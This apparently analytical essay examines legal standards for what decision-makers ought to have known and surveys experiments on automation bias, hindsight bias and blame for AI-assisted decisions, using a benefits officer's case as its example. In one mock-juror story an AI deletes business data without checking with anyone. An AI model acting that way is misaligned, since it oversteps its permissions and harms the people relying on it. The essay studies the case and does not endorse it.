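Lawyers usually grade ignorance more finely than philosophers do. In *Baden v Société Générale* (1983), an English case about a bank that paid out trust money on dishonest instructions, Mr Justice Peter Gibson listed five kinds of knowledge: actual knowledge; shutting one's eyes to the obvious; recklessly failing to make inquiries that an honest and reasonable person would make; knowing facts that would have revealed the truth to such a person; and knowing facts that would have prompted such a person to inquire. Lawyers usually call the last two constructive knowledge. The fifth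 kind might cover an officer who handles a disability claim that apparently contains no medical evidence, if that is odd enough to prompt a reasonable officer to check.

*Wilful blindness* requires much more. The leading American case, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), concerned a deep fryer whose outside stays cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, bought one of SEB's fryers there, copied everything except its appearance and sold the copies to an American firm. That fryer carried no American patent markings because SEB had made it for a foreign market. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's design, and he missed SEB's patent.

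The U.S. Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The court rejected a looser test, under which ignoring a known risk was enough, but still upheld the verdict against Pentalpha. Justice Kennedy dissented because he thought wilful blindness is not knowledge and judges should not stretch a statute to cover it. An officer who was merely hurried would not meet the court's test, but one who had learned that the summaries left out letters, and stopped opening files to avoid finding any, probably would.

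Public bodies have a duty to inquire even if they suspect nothing. In *Secretary of State for Education v Tameside* (1976), a newly elected council abandoned a plan to turn its grammar schools into comprehensives that September. The Education Secretary ordered it to carry out the plan, believing that too little time remained to select pupils properly. The House of Lords ruled against him because he had no adequate basis for finding the council unreasonable. Lord Diplock said that a minister must ask himself the right question and "take reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information".

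Courts apply the duty to inquire loosely. In the 2014 dispute over where to rebury Richard III, English judges explained that the public body decides how far to inquire. A court steps in only if no reasonable body could have thought its inquiries sufficient, not because the judge would have liked more.

Equality law can demand more. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), Bridges, whose face the police had probably scanned in Cardiff, challenged their use of facial recognition software. For commercial reasons, the manufacturer would not reveal what data it had trained the software on. The Court of Appeal held that the force had broken its statutory duty to consider equality because it had never tried to satisfy itself that the software was not biased by race or sex. The court did not find that the software was biased, and Bridges did not have to prove that it was, because the breach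 was the failure to check. The case is the clearest example of this view in British law on software. A benefits department that had never checked whether its program handled some disabilities worse than others would be in a similar position.

Company directors owe a weaker duty, to have some way of hearing bad news. Caremark, an American healthcare company, paid about $250 million to settle claims over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders sued its directors on the company's behalf for failing to notice the payments. Chancellor Allen of the Delaware Court of Chancery approved a settlement of the shareholders' suit in 1996. He wrote that directors are liable for such ignorance only after a sustained or systematic failure of oversight, such as making no attempt at all to set up a reporting system. Delaware's courts later extended liability to directors who have a system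 but consciously ignore it.

Shareholders rarely win under this rule, but in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court let their claim proceed past the first stage. Three people had died after eating listeria-contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries. According to the complaint, managers had received alarming reports about hygiene for years, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular time for discussing food safety. The directors could not defend themselves by showing that managers had discussed safety, because the law required the board itself to make a good-faith effort to be informed.

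### Senior managers and AI

Britain's financial regulators can discipline an individual for failing to prevent a firm's breach of the rules. The government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) links the regime, which began in 2016, to low confidence in financial regulation after the banking crisis. A senior manager is guilty of misconduct if the firm broke a rule in an area she managed and she did not take the steps someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid the breach.

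The best example so far involves software but not AI. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them could not use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 under a conduct rule that also requires reasonable steps. A sister company had built the platform and relied on many subcontractors. Abarca had accepted the sister company's assurances about the subcontractors' readiness without obtaining enough evidence. The PRA expected him to ask what the assurances were based on, though not to read the code himself.

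Regulators have been less clear about what a manager must understand about AI. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* recommended that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) publish guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance senior managers need about AI that could harm consumers. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the committee found that the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority were not doing enough.

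The Treasury, the FCA and the Bank of England all rejected the committee's charge that they were taking a "wait and see" approach to AI, according to FIN's *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026). They answered that existing rules already apply to AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the FCA pointed to an update it issued in 2024 on how those rules, including the senior managers regime, cover AI. The FCA also promised examples of good and poor practice instead of new rules.

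In July, the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) made seven recommendations to the regulator's board, including monitoring the move to autonomous AI and adapting the rules. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says the senior managers regime will stay as it is, although the firm expects the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous systems.

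The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) provided the promised examples in October. A Latham & Watkins note, republished in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), described them as help with applying the existing framework, but David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought they did little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). In late November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out the regulator's expectations for AI agents, which can carry out financial tasks themselves. Firms that use agents, and their senior managers, keep their regulatory obligations, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports.

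So the test is still what a person in the manager's position could reasonably be expected to do. That is vague, but Abarca's case makes it somewhat more specific. A manager needs to know what her firm uses a language model for, who has tested it on that task and what the tests found, and a supplier's assurance is not enough. She probably does not need to understand how the model works.

### Commanders and the information available to them

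The longest debate over whether a superior must look for bad news is in military law. Under the doctrine of *command responsibility*, a commander can be guilty of her troops' crimes if she failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, applies this doctrine to military commanders who knew or "should have known" of the crimes. It sets a more lenient standard for civilian superiors, who are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

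Judges have disagreed about how much the duty requires. In the *Čelebići* case, about a prison camp in Bosnia, the appeal judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal held in 2001 that a superior is liable only if she had information that put her on notice. A report that some of her soldiers were violent, or had been drinking before a mission, could be enough. But a superior without such information was not guilty merely for failing to seek it.

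In the 2009 case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, the International Criminal Court's pre-trial judges took the stricter view that "should have known" imposes an active duty on commanders to find out what their troops are doing, whether or not they have received any warning. This reading was never fully tested, because the trial judges convicted Bemba on the finding that he actually knew, and the appeal judges acquitted him in 2018 on other grounds.

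A separate rule governs a commander's own decisions about what to attack or destroy. Lothar Rendulic, a German general retreating through northern Norway in 1944, had homes and other buildings destroyed across the region because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him, but they did not. An American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him of other charges in 1948 but acquitted him of this one, because he could honestly have judged the destruction necessary from the situation as it appeared to him. When Britain ratified the main modern treaty on the conduct of war in 1998, it declared that commanders have to decide on information "reasonably available to them at the relevant time".

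This *available-information rule* protects commanders from being judged in hindsight, but the word "reasonably" limits the protection. A drone image that a commander could have called up in a minute was available to her, even if she never asked for it. An image on another unit's server, which nobody had told her about, probably was not. By the same reasoning, an image was available to an officer who had a working link, but probably not to one whose account was locked.

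The standards differ in how much inquiry they require, but much less in who has to prove a failure.

| Standard | Who must prove it | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Wilful blindness | The person suing, or the prosecutor in a criminal case | The defendant believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided learning it |
| Sufficient inquiry (*Tameside*) | The person challenging the decision | No reasonable public body would have thought the inquiries sufficient |
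| Directors' oversight (*Caremark*) | The shareholders | The directors made no good-faith effort to set up a reporting system, or knowingly ignored it |
| Senior managers' reasonable steps | The regulator | The firm broke a rule in the manager's area and she did not take steps that were reasonable for her post |
| Command responsibility | The prosecutor, beyond reasonable doubt | The commander knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to act |

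A 2013 Act would have reversed the burden of proof for senior managers in banks, making them prove that they had taken reasonable steps. Parliament dropped the idea in 2016, before regulators had used it, after objections that it was unfair to individuals. As a result, all five standards make the accuser prove what somebody else could have found out, which is difficult if that person's organisation kept no record.

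### When the tool could have found the answer

A powerful search tool makes it easier to find things out, so there seems to be less excuse for not knowing them. An American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), supports this. In a 1928 gale, two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing. Their captains had missed the storm warnings because the tugs had no working radios. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable even though few tugs carried radios, because a set was cheap and an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

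Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, apply this reasoning to AI, though they reject making an AI system a legal person. They propose that courts examine a system's goals as evidence of what the people behind it intended, its predictions as evidence of what they foresaw, and its safeguards as evidence of the care they took. A developer cannot call a harm unforeseeable if the system's own logs had predicted it, just as a drug company cannot disclaim a side effect that appeared in its trials. Mukherjee and Chang write that the standard "scales with the sophistication of the system", so a developer whose system predicts more has a greater duty to monitor those predictions and act on them.

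They write that sentence about developers, who built the system and can read its logs. They judge users less strictly, by the system's "known or knowable" characteristics. In their example, a research assistant program sends out other programs that copy protected material. A naive user who asked only for a market report bears little responsibility, while a sophisticated user who deliberately exploited the program's weakness bears a lot.

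The benefits officer does not fit either description. Suppose her program could also search the whole file, and she could have found the consultant's letter in seconds by asking about medical evidence. She had four minutes for each case, and nobody had shown her the search function. She is not naive in Mukherjee and Chang's sense, because considering the evidence was her job, and she did not exploit anything. If "knowable" covers everything she could have found with the program, she counts as knowing the contents of every file in the archive from the day the department installed it. Staff would then become more blameworthy whenever their department bought such software, even if they knew no more than before.

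"Knowable" has to mean knowable by the officer, with the time and skill she had. The higher standard still applies to whoever decided how much time and training she got. Mukherjee and Chang cite a formula that Hand devised in a later case, under which a person is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size, or *B* < *P* × *L*. If one summary in fifty leads to a wrongful refusal that costs the claimant £5,000, and reading the original documents would prevent it, then relying on the summary costs claimants an average of £100 a case. If reading the documents takes five minutes of an officer's time, at £24 an hour, the precaution costs £2. The department was plainly careless not to pay for it. The £2 figure does not apply to the officer, because she would have had to take those five minutes from the next claimant.

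Lack of training is a harder excuse to accept, since patients and claimants need people who can do the job. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986), a junior doctor put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery. The oxygen monitor therefore gave false readings, and the baby received too much oxygen, the same mistake Smith's imaginary doctor made. The Court of Appeal held that the junior's inexperience did not lower the standard of care, which depended on the post he held. It found that he had met this standard by asking a senior colleague to check his work, but that the colleague had been negligent in missing the error. One judge added that a health authority could be at fault for staffing a unit with people without the necessary skill. The House of Lords later ordered a new trial on whether the oxygen had caused the baby's blindness.

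*Wilsher* suggests a fair rule for untrained users. An officer who knows that she does not understand a program should tell someone, and after that her managers are responsible for the problem. But she cannot report a gap in her knowledge that she is unaware of, such as not knowing that a search function exists.

Mukherjee and Chang's approach is more convincing for organisations that ignore plain warnings. They discuss ShotSpotter, a system that detects gunshots by sound. Police arrested a man based on an alert that a company analyst had reviewed, and he spent nearly a year in a Chicago jail before prosecutors dropped the case. Chicago's inspector general reported in 2021 that only 9.1% of police responses to ShotSpotter alerts produced documented evidence of a gun crime. The company disputes the report's methods. Mukherjee and Chang treat the report as strong evidence that both the company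 and the city had constructive knowledge of the problem. Nobody could have consulted it before an arrest that came earlier, but once it was published, the city could learn that the alerts were weak evidence simply by reading its own inspector's report, without any special skill.

### Choosing not to know

Experiments give some reason to be suspicious when ignorance is convenient. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang asked students to divide money between themselves and an anonymous partner. In the basic version, a student could take $6 and leave the partner $1, or take $5 and leave $5. Of 19 students, 14 chose the equal split.

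In another version, students saw their own payments but not their partner's. A coin toss had already decided whether the $6 option would leave the partner $1 or $5, and students could find out which by clicking a button. Clicking cost nothing, but 14 of the 32 students did not click. Among the 16 students for whom the payments were the same as in the basic version, 10 (63%) took the $6, compared with 26% when students could not avoid knowing.

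A third version is closer to the case of a missing audit log. The computer could cut in at a random moment and choose for the student, so the partner could not tell who had made the choice. Students had enough time to choose before it cut in, and just over half of those who chose took the selfish option.

These were small groups, but later studies found much the same thing. Linh Vu and colleagues combined 56 comparisons from such experiments in *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), covering 6,531 people and 33,603 decisions. On average, 40% avoided information they could easily have obtained, and generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could stay ignorant than when they were told the consequences.

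Not all of this is excuse-making. People who chose to learn the consequences were more generous, by about seven percentage points, than people who were told them, which suggests that generous people are more likely to look. Those who didn't look may include people who did not care or could not be bothered to click, as well as people who wanted an excuse. Unlike these students, who kept an extra dollar by not looking, the benefits officer gained nothing from refusing a claim, except perhaps time.

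An experiment by Zachary Grossman (2014) varied the effort needed to learn how a choice would affect a partner. When participants had to click to find out, 45% stayed ignorant. When they had to click either way, 25% stayed ignorant. When the information would appear unless they clicked to avoid it, 3% did so. A department that wants its officers to read medical letters should probably put the letters on the screen and require a click to close them.

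### Whether a duty to know rewards keeping no record

The students had no duty to look, so these experiments cannot show whether such a duty would change behaviour. In principle, it should make people more likely to look. If only actual knowledge counts, looking is risky, because a person who opens the file becomes responsible for what it contains. Under a rule based on what she ought to have known, she is no better off leaving the file closed.

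But such a rule can still reward a department for keeping no log if the claimant has the burden of proof. An organisation that tests its software and records the failures creates the best evidence against itself. Mukherjee and Chang's proposal has this difficulty, because a developer could reduce the evidence of what it foresaw by building a system that logs fewer warnings. Their partial answer is that American product law already treats sellers as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed, and that a failure to test should itself count as evidence of carelessness.

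*Marchand* shows how a court can apply the same reasoning to missing records. The shareholder had used a right to inspect company records, and the minutes of Blue Bell's board contained no regular discussion of food safety. At that early stage of the case, the Delaware Supreme Court inferred that there had been none. Minutes showing that the directors had asked questions would have helped them. Delaware narrowed shareholders' inspection rights in 2025, but the new law lets a judge order a company without proper minutes to hand over equivalent records, which could include emails.

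The same idea would suit the benefits department. The law could require it to test its summaries and record what officers can open. It could treat a missing record as a breach by the department without presuming anything about the officer. A dishonest department might still run easy tests or write flattering minutes, but it would have to create false or misleading evidence, which is riskier than keeping none, and an outsider could repeat the tests.

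The benefits officer is at fault if she had the link, time and training to find the consultant's letter and did not look, but not if her department denied her any of these and she had no reason to suspect a problem. The department is at fault in either case unless it can show that it took reasonable steps to find out what its summaries omitted and whether its officers could check them.

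## What experiments show about reviewers and those who judge them

Whether it is fair to blame the benefits officer for missing the consultant's letter depends partly on how often people in her position catch such omissions. It also depends on whether a manager or tribunal that has read the letter can still judge what she could have known without it. Researchers have tested both abilities, many of them in 2025 and 2026.

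Most research on reviewers concerns *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence. A person may act on wrong advice, or may overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. The officer made the second kind of mistake, since nothing in her summary was false. Most experiments test the first kind by planting wrong advice, probably because it is easier to measure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), how strong the bias is and how long it lasts appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to account for their decisions.

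### A link that most people never click

The experiment closest to the officer's situation is in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 308 American adults trivia questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from an invented language model called Theta, and half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three real and relevant web pages, some with both and some with neither.

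| What came with Theta's answer | Participants who agreed when it was right | Participants who agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong unaided, so agreement with wrong answers is high in every row. The differences between the rows are more informative. Links alone cut agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points, even though participants opened them in only about a quarter of the tasks that had them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link.

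So a department that gives its officers a working link to the file will probably prevent some mistakes, but it cannot assume that an officer who had a link used it. It is harder to say whether failing to click is a fault. These participants were earning $3.75 for 15 minutes' work and owed nobody an accurate answer, whereas the officer had a duty to consider the evidence. If most officers also ignored their links, that would not excuse her, just as the rarity of radios on tugs did not excuse the owners in *The T.J. Hooper*. But it would suggest that the department had designed the job badly.

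### Errors in plain sight

A reviewer may open the right document and still not understand it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions, supposedly extracted by an AI, which the workers had to mark as right or wrong. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors among them. Everything a worker needed was on the screen, including the rules for what counted as a correct figure.

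Workers caught 82% of errors such as mistyped digits and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules. A perfect log of this experiment would show that every worker had the necessary information in front of them, but not that they could have used it. Similarly, a working link would not show that a benefits officer could read clinical shorthand.

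The experiment also varied workload and pay. Some workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong, and they marked fewer as wrong. They missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy was similar, at 68% against 66% for the others. A benefits office creates a similar temptation if an officer can accept a summary with one click but has to write a paragraph to depart from it.

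A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of workers made no consistent difference. Beck and colleagues suggest that the workers may already have been doing their best, or that the bonus was too small. Attitudes to AI mattered more. Sceptical workers were more accurate than those who liked AI, but they also rejected more correct figures.

The time a worker took had almost no correlation with accuracy, although slower workers did somewhat better once the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes and other differences. This counts against treating a long review as evidence of real consideration, but a very short one can still show that there was none.

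### Professionals do better, but not always

People seem to be harder to mislead when they review output from their own field. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimates. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing the AI's estimate.

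The experts judged half of the images under a time limit. Time pressure did not make these switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger, and the experts relied more on the AI. More experienced experts relied on it less. This gives some support to blaming whoever set the caseload. But even under time pressure, the experts' own first estimates influenced their final answers slightly more than the AI's estimates did, so they had not simply stopped thinking.

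In a trial described by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. For some of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into its suggestions. About 70% of the physicians chose to consult it, and those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Evidence that a department trained its reviewers is therefore not enough to show that they can catch errors.

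Other results point the opposite way. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the United States Military Academy with members of the general public on an identification task with AI advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed radiologists who use an AI tool to detect bleeding in the skull. Of the 65 who answered, about half said they trusted the tool when it agreed with them, and only two said they trusted it when it contradicted their first impression. People may defer more in practice than they admit in a survey.

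The choice of participants probably explains part of this disagreement. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four. Several of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a stranger would reoffend. All four that found no bias gave experts tasks suited to them, and the other studies that did this found much weaker evidence of bias.

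Ben Green's conclusion that people mostly cannot provide the oversight that policies expect therefore seems too broad, but these mixed results strengthen his proposal that agencies test their own oversight before relying on it. A reviewer who knows the field, has the material and has some reason to care can often catch a machine's mistakes. If all three were true of the benefits officer, the experiments are not grounds for excusing her.

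An experiment lasting fifteen minutes cannot reproduce the conditions under which the officer reads the hundredth summary of the week. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports that people in his experiments relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers, and later missed even obvious errors. The systems in many of these studies are also old. Kim and colleagues generated Theta's answers in the summer of 2024, and the 44 physicians consulted GPT-4o. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but reviewers may become worse at catching those that remain because they have less reason to expect any.

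### Explanations that increase trust in wrong answers

Baum and colleagues argue that a reviewer needs the reasons for a program's output before she can be responsible for relying on it. The results for Theta suggest a danger in giving her those reasons. Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 points, but also with wrong ones by almost five. With an explanation, participants were more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, whether Theta was right or not.

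Baum and colleagues could fairly reply that they had a different kind of explanation in mind, since Theta's explanations were arguments that its answer was correct rather than descriptions of how a program had reached it. In the 2026 paper *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tested something closer to what Baum and colleagues proposed. Two hundred participants judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000, with advice from a program. About half also saw an estimate of how much each feature of the car had influenced the program's answer. The researchers tampered with some of the program's input so that the program was right only half the time.

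The researchers then looked at how often participants abandoned a right answer for the program's wrong one. Participants who found the program more transparent did this less, other things being equal. But they also thought the program more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and people with those beliefs were misled more often. On the researchers' scale, the direct effect of finding the program more transparent was −0.255, and the indirect effect through those beliefs was +0.428. The net effect was +0.173, so participants who found the program more transparent were misled more often overall.

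The evidence for this chain is weaker than it appears from the figures. Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned only the explanations, so the links between transparency, trust and mistakes are correlations. The simple correlation between seeing an explanation and being misled was 0.105, which could easily arise by chance among 200 people. Explanations may still serve other purposes, as *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports for parole decisions.

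Still, the finding about responsibility is a problem for Baum and colleagues. They want explanations so that a human can properly answer for the decision, but the participants who best understood the program's reasoning were more willing to hold the program responsible. This weakens the claim that an explanation is enough to make a reviewer answerable, though not the principle that people should not be blamed for what they could not know. A department should not treat an explanation as a substitute for the underlying file.

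### Warnings that help reviewers

Reviewers do better when they are shown where to look for errors. In the randomised trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice in three cases contained serious errors. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with a score and a traffic light for each piece of advice, based on ratings by three other language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit is probably real but could be small.

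Some wrong explanations include facts that contradict them. Theta's explanation of why more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, which puts Brazil's share at about half. When a wrong explanation contradicted itself like this, 69.7% of participants agreed with the answer, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Most people still missed the contradiction or ignored it. The comparison rests on only three questions, which may have differed in other ways.

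When a summary omits a letter without saying so, the officer has no such contradiction to notice. Her department could supply a warning, for instance by having a second program compare each summary with the list of documents in the file. The department can easily measure how many omissions its officers miss and reduce that number, which supports the view that failing to find out is itself the fault, at least for the department. If it installed such a warning, it would have to test that too, since officers would presumably become less careful when no warning appeared.

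### Judging after the harm is known

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency of people who know that an event happened to think it was more predictable than it was. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski showed that it affects judgments of negligence in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and about three quarters thought the risk was too small to justify it. Other participants learned that a flood had happened, and most of them judged that the city had been negligent not to take the precaution.

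The problem is particularly clear in radiology, because the image that the radiologist misread is still available. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, a radiologist who wrote widely on malpractice. He says that once a lawyer points out an abnormality and it becomes "so obvious that lay persons sitting as jurors can see it", it is difficult to convince them that a trained specialist could reasonably have missed it. But the jurors know that there is an abnormality and where to look for it, which the radiologist did not know when reading the image.

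The consultant's letter has the same effect. A tribunal that has read it will probably find the lack of medical evidence in the officer's summary suspicious. When she read the summary, it may have looked like dozens of others for people who had enclosed none. The legal test for constructive knowledge is whether the facts she had would have prompted a reasonable officer to inquire, and hindsight bias distorts that judgement. An investigator could reduce the distortion by giving the same summary to other officers, mixed in with ordinary cases, and counting how many open the file.

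Holding the office accountable through its reasons and its record largely avoids this problem, because a judge can compare the refusal with the file without having to imagine what the officer would have suspected.

### The radiologist who disagreed with the AI

Experiments with mock jurors show how much a machine's behaviour can change people's judgement of the human who used it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one, led by Michael Bernstein, with more than 1,300 members of the public. In one of its cases, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and the patient sued.

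The radiologist missed the same bleed in every version of the story. When the story mentioned no AI, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient. Nearly three quarters did when an AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. When the AI had also missed it, half sided with the patient, but only a third did if they were told how often the AI's all-clears were wrong.

Some of this difference is reasonable. A radiologist whose AI has flagged a scan has been warned, and so has more information than one without an AI. But the value of a warning depends on how many are false, and only 12 of the 65 radiologists in the haemorrhage survey thought their tool's false alarms were acceptably rare. A juror who does not know the false alarm rate cannot tell whether the radiologist ignored a strong warning or a weak one.

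The jurors were more lenient when the AI also missed the bleed, which is harder to defend. The AI's failure is some evidence that the bleed was hard to see, but it does not show how carefully the radiologist looked. By the same reasoning, a benefits officer who never tried to open the file might escape criticism because her program had missed the letter too.

The same research group then varied how the radiologist had worked. In this experiment the AI correctly flagged the scan and the radiologist wrongly overruled it. Some participants read that she had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others read that she had looked at it first without the AI and then again with it. According to the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) found against her when she had looked once, compared with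 74 of 140 (52.9%) when she had looked twice.

This supports the view that decision-makers should be able to show that they gave a decision real consideration, since outsiders give credit for it. It also shows how an organisation might exploit that credit, because the second reading reduced the radiologist's legal risk in a case where it did nothing for the patient. The experiment did not test whether reading first makes radiologists more accurate. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether a double reading would help a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

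A larger experiment shows similar attitudes in two legal systems. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated an American study, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), and extended it to Germany, where courts rely mainly on experts they appoint. Participants read about a doctor who gave a cancer patient either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one, after an AI had recommended one or the other. In every version, the patient was harmed. The 1,202 American laypeople, 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German physicians rated how reasonable the decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

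All three groups rated a doctor who accepted the AI's recommendation of standard care as more reasonable than one who rejected it. The Americans' average ratings were 5.45 and 4.74. But the doctor who rejected the advice also departed from standard care, so comparing two doctors who both gave an unusual dose is a better test of how the AI's advice affected the ratings. The Americans' average rating was 5.16 when the AI had recommended that dose and 4.74 when it had advised against it. The German physicians also rated these two doctors differently, while the German laypeople rated them nearly the same.

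These differences are modest, and even the lowest-rated decision scored above the middle of the scale. Because every patient came to harm, the experiment cannot measure hindsight bias either. But it does suggest that an AI's advice can influence professional judges.

All of these participants read short written stories alone. Real jurors hear from witnesses and competing experts and then argue with one another, which may reduce or increase these effects. Courts that review officials' decisions usually have no jury.

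### Where the blame goes when the machine cannot take it

The officer's case involves more people than a radiologist and a patient. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault among the victim, the company that deployed an AI system, the person who used it and the system. Each juror judged two of four stories, which were about a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data.

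About 36% of the jurors assigned some fault to the AI in at least one story. One of them blamed it for deleting data "without checking with anyone first". Nguyen and colleagues then told everyone that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors whose first divisions were the same gave second divisions that differed from one another.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
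|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror moved all of the AI's share to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another raised every share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The third moved fault to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Whether the second juror treated the user unfairly depends on who should answer for the AI. If the deployer should, as an employer answers for its staff, then none of the AI's share of fault should shift to the victim or user. By that standard, fault wrongly shifted to one or both of them in 71 of the 97 cases (73%) in which a juror had blamed the AI. If it is fair for everyone's share to grow in proportion, fault wrongly shifted to them in 26 of 95 cases (27%).

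The lower figure is still evidence for Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, because some people assigned extra fault to an individual once they could no longer blame the machine. But by the proportional standard, most jurors did not do this. The "users" in these stories were also people who had given an AI instructions for their own purposes, not employees reviewing the output of an employer's program.

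The jurors were more consistent in ranking the parties by fault than in deciding how much fault each deserved. Each juror also answered questions about who had caused the harm, who had a duty to prevent it and who was able to prevent it. When a juror's answers placed one party above another, the juror gave the higher party at least as much fault 84% of the time, compared with about 58% if the shares were shuffled at random. But when a juror's answers for two parties were identical, their shares were within ten percentage points only 37% of the time, compared with 27% at random. Jurors therefore seem to apply conditions much like those philosophers set for blame, but they don't agree on how much blame follows.

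The jurors learned from these stories what they needed to know about duties and abilities, such as whether an account was locked. The experiment shows that ordinary people can use such facts when they have them, which is a good reason to find out the facts. It does not show what people assume when the facts are missing.

### How overseers judge themselves

Reviewers' own sense of responsibility is not a reliable guide either. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen showed six possible actions, and supporting software let participants choose from one, two, four or all six of them. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

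Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those with more, and it made no difference whether they had two, four or six. Participants could also reject every action, so even those with one had a formal veto, but they rarely used it and it does not seem to have felt like a choice. This fits the British regulator's position that a reviewer must be able to influence the decision in practice. The result also suggests that an organisation could make staff feel responsible by offering a second option, even a poor one.

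The benefits officer would probably feel responsible for the refusal because she could have granted the claim instead. But if her account was locked, she lacked information, and having a choice did not give it to her. A department should not treat her remorse as an admission that she could have known.

### Whether liability makes people more careful

If liability made reviewers check more carefully, that would be a reason to blame them even when their knowledge is in doubt. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, use a mathematical model to examine when liability has this effect. In the model, a manufacturer chooses how accurate to make a prediction program. A user then decides whether to buy it and how much effort to put into her own judgement. If her decision harms a third party, the law divides the cost between the manufacturer and the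 user.

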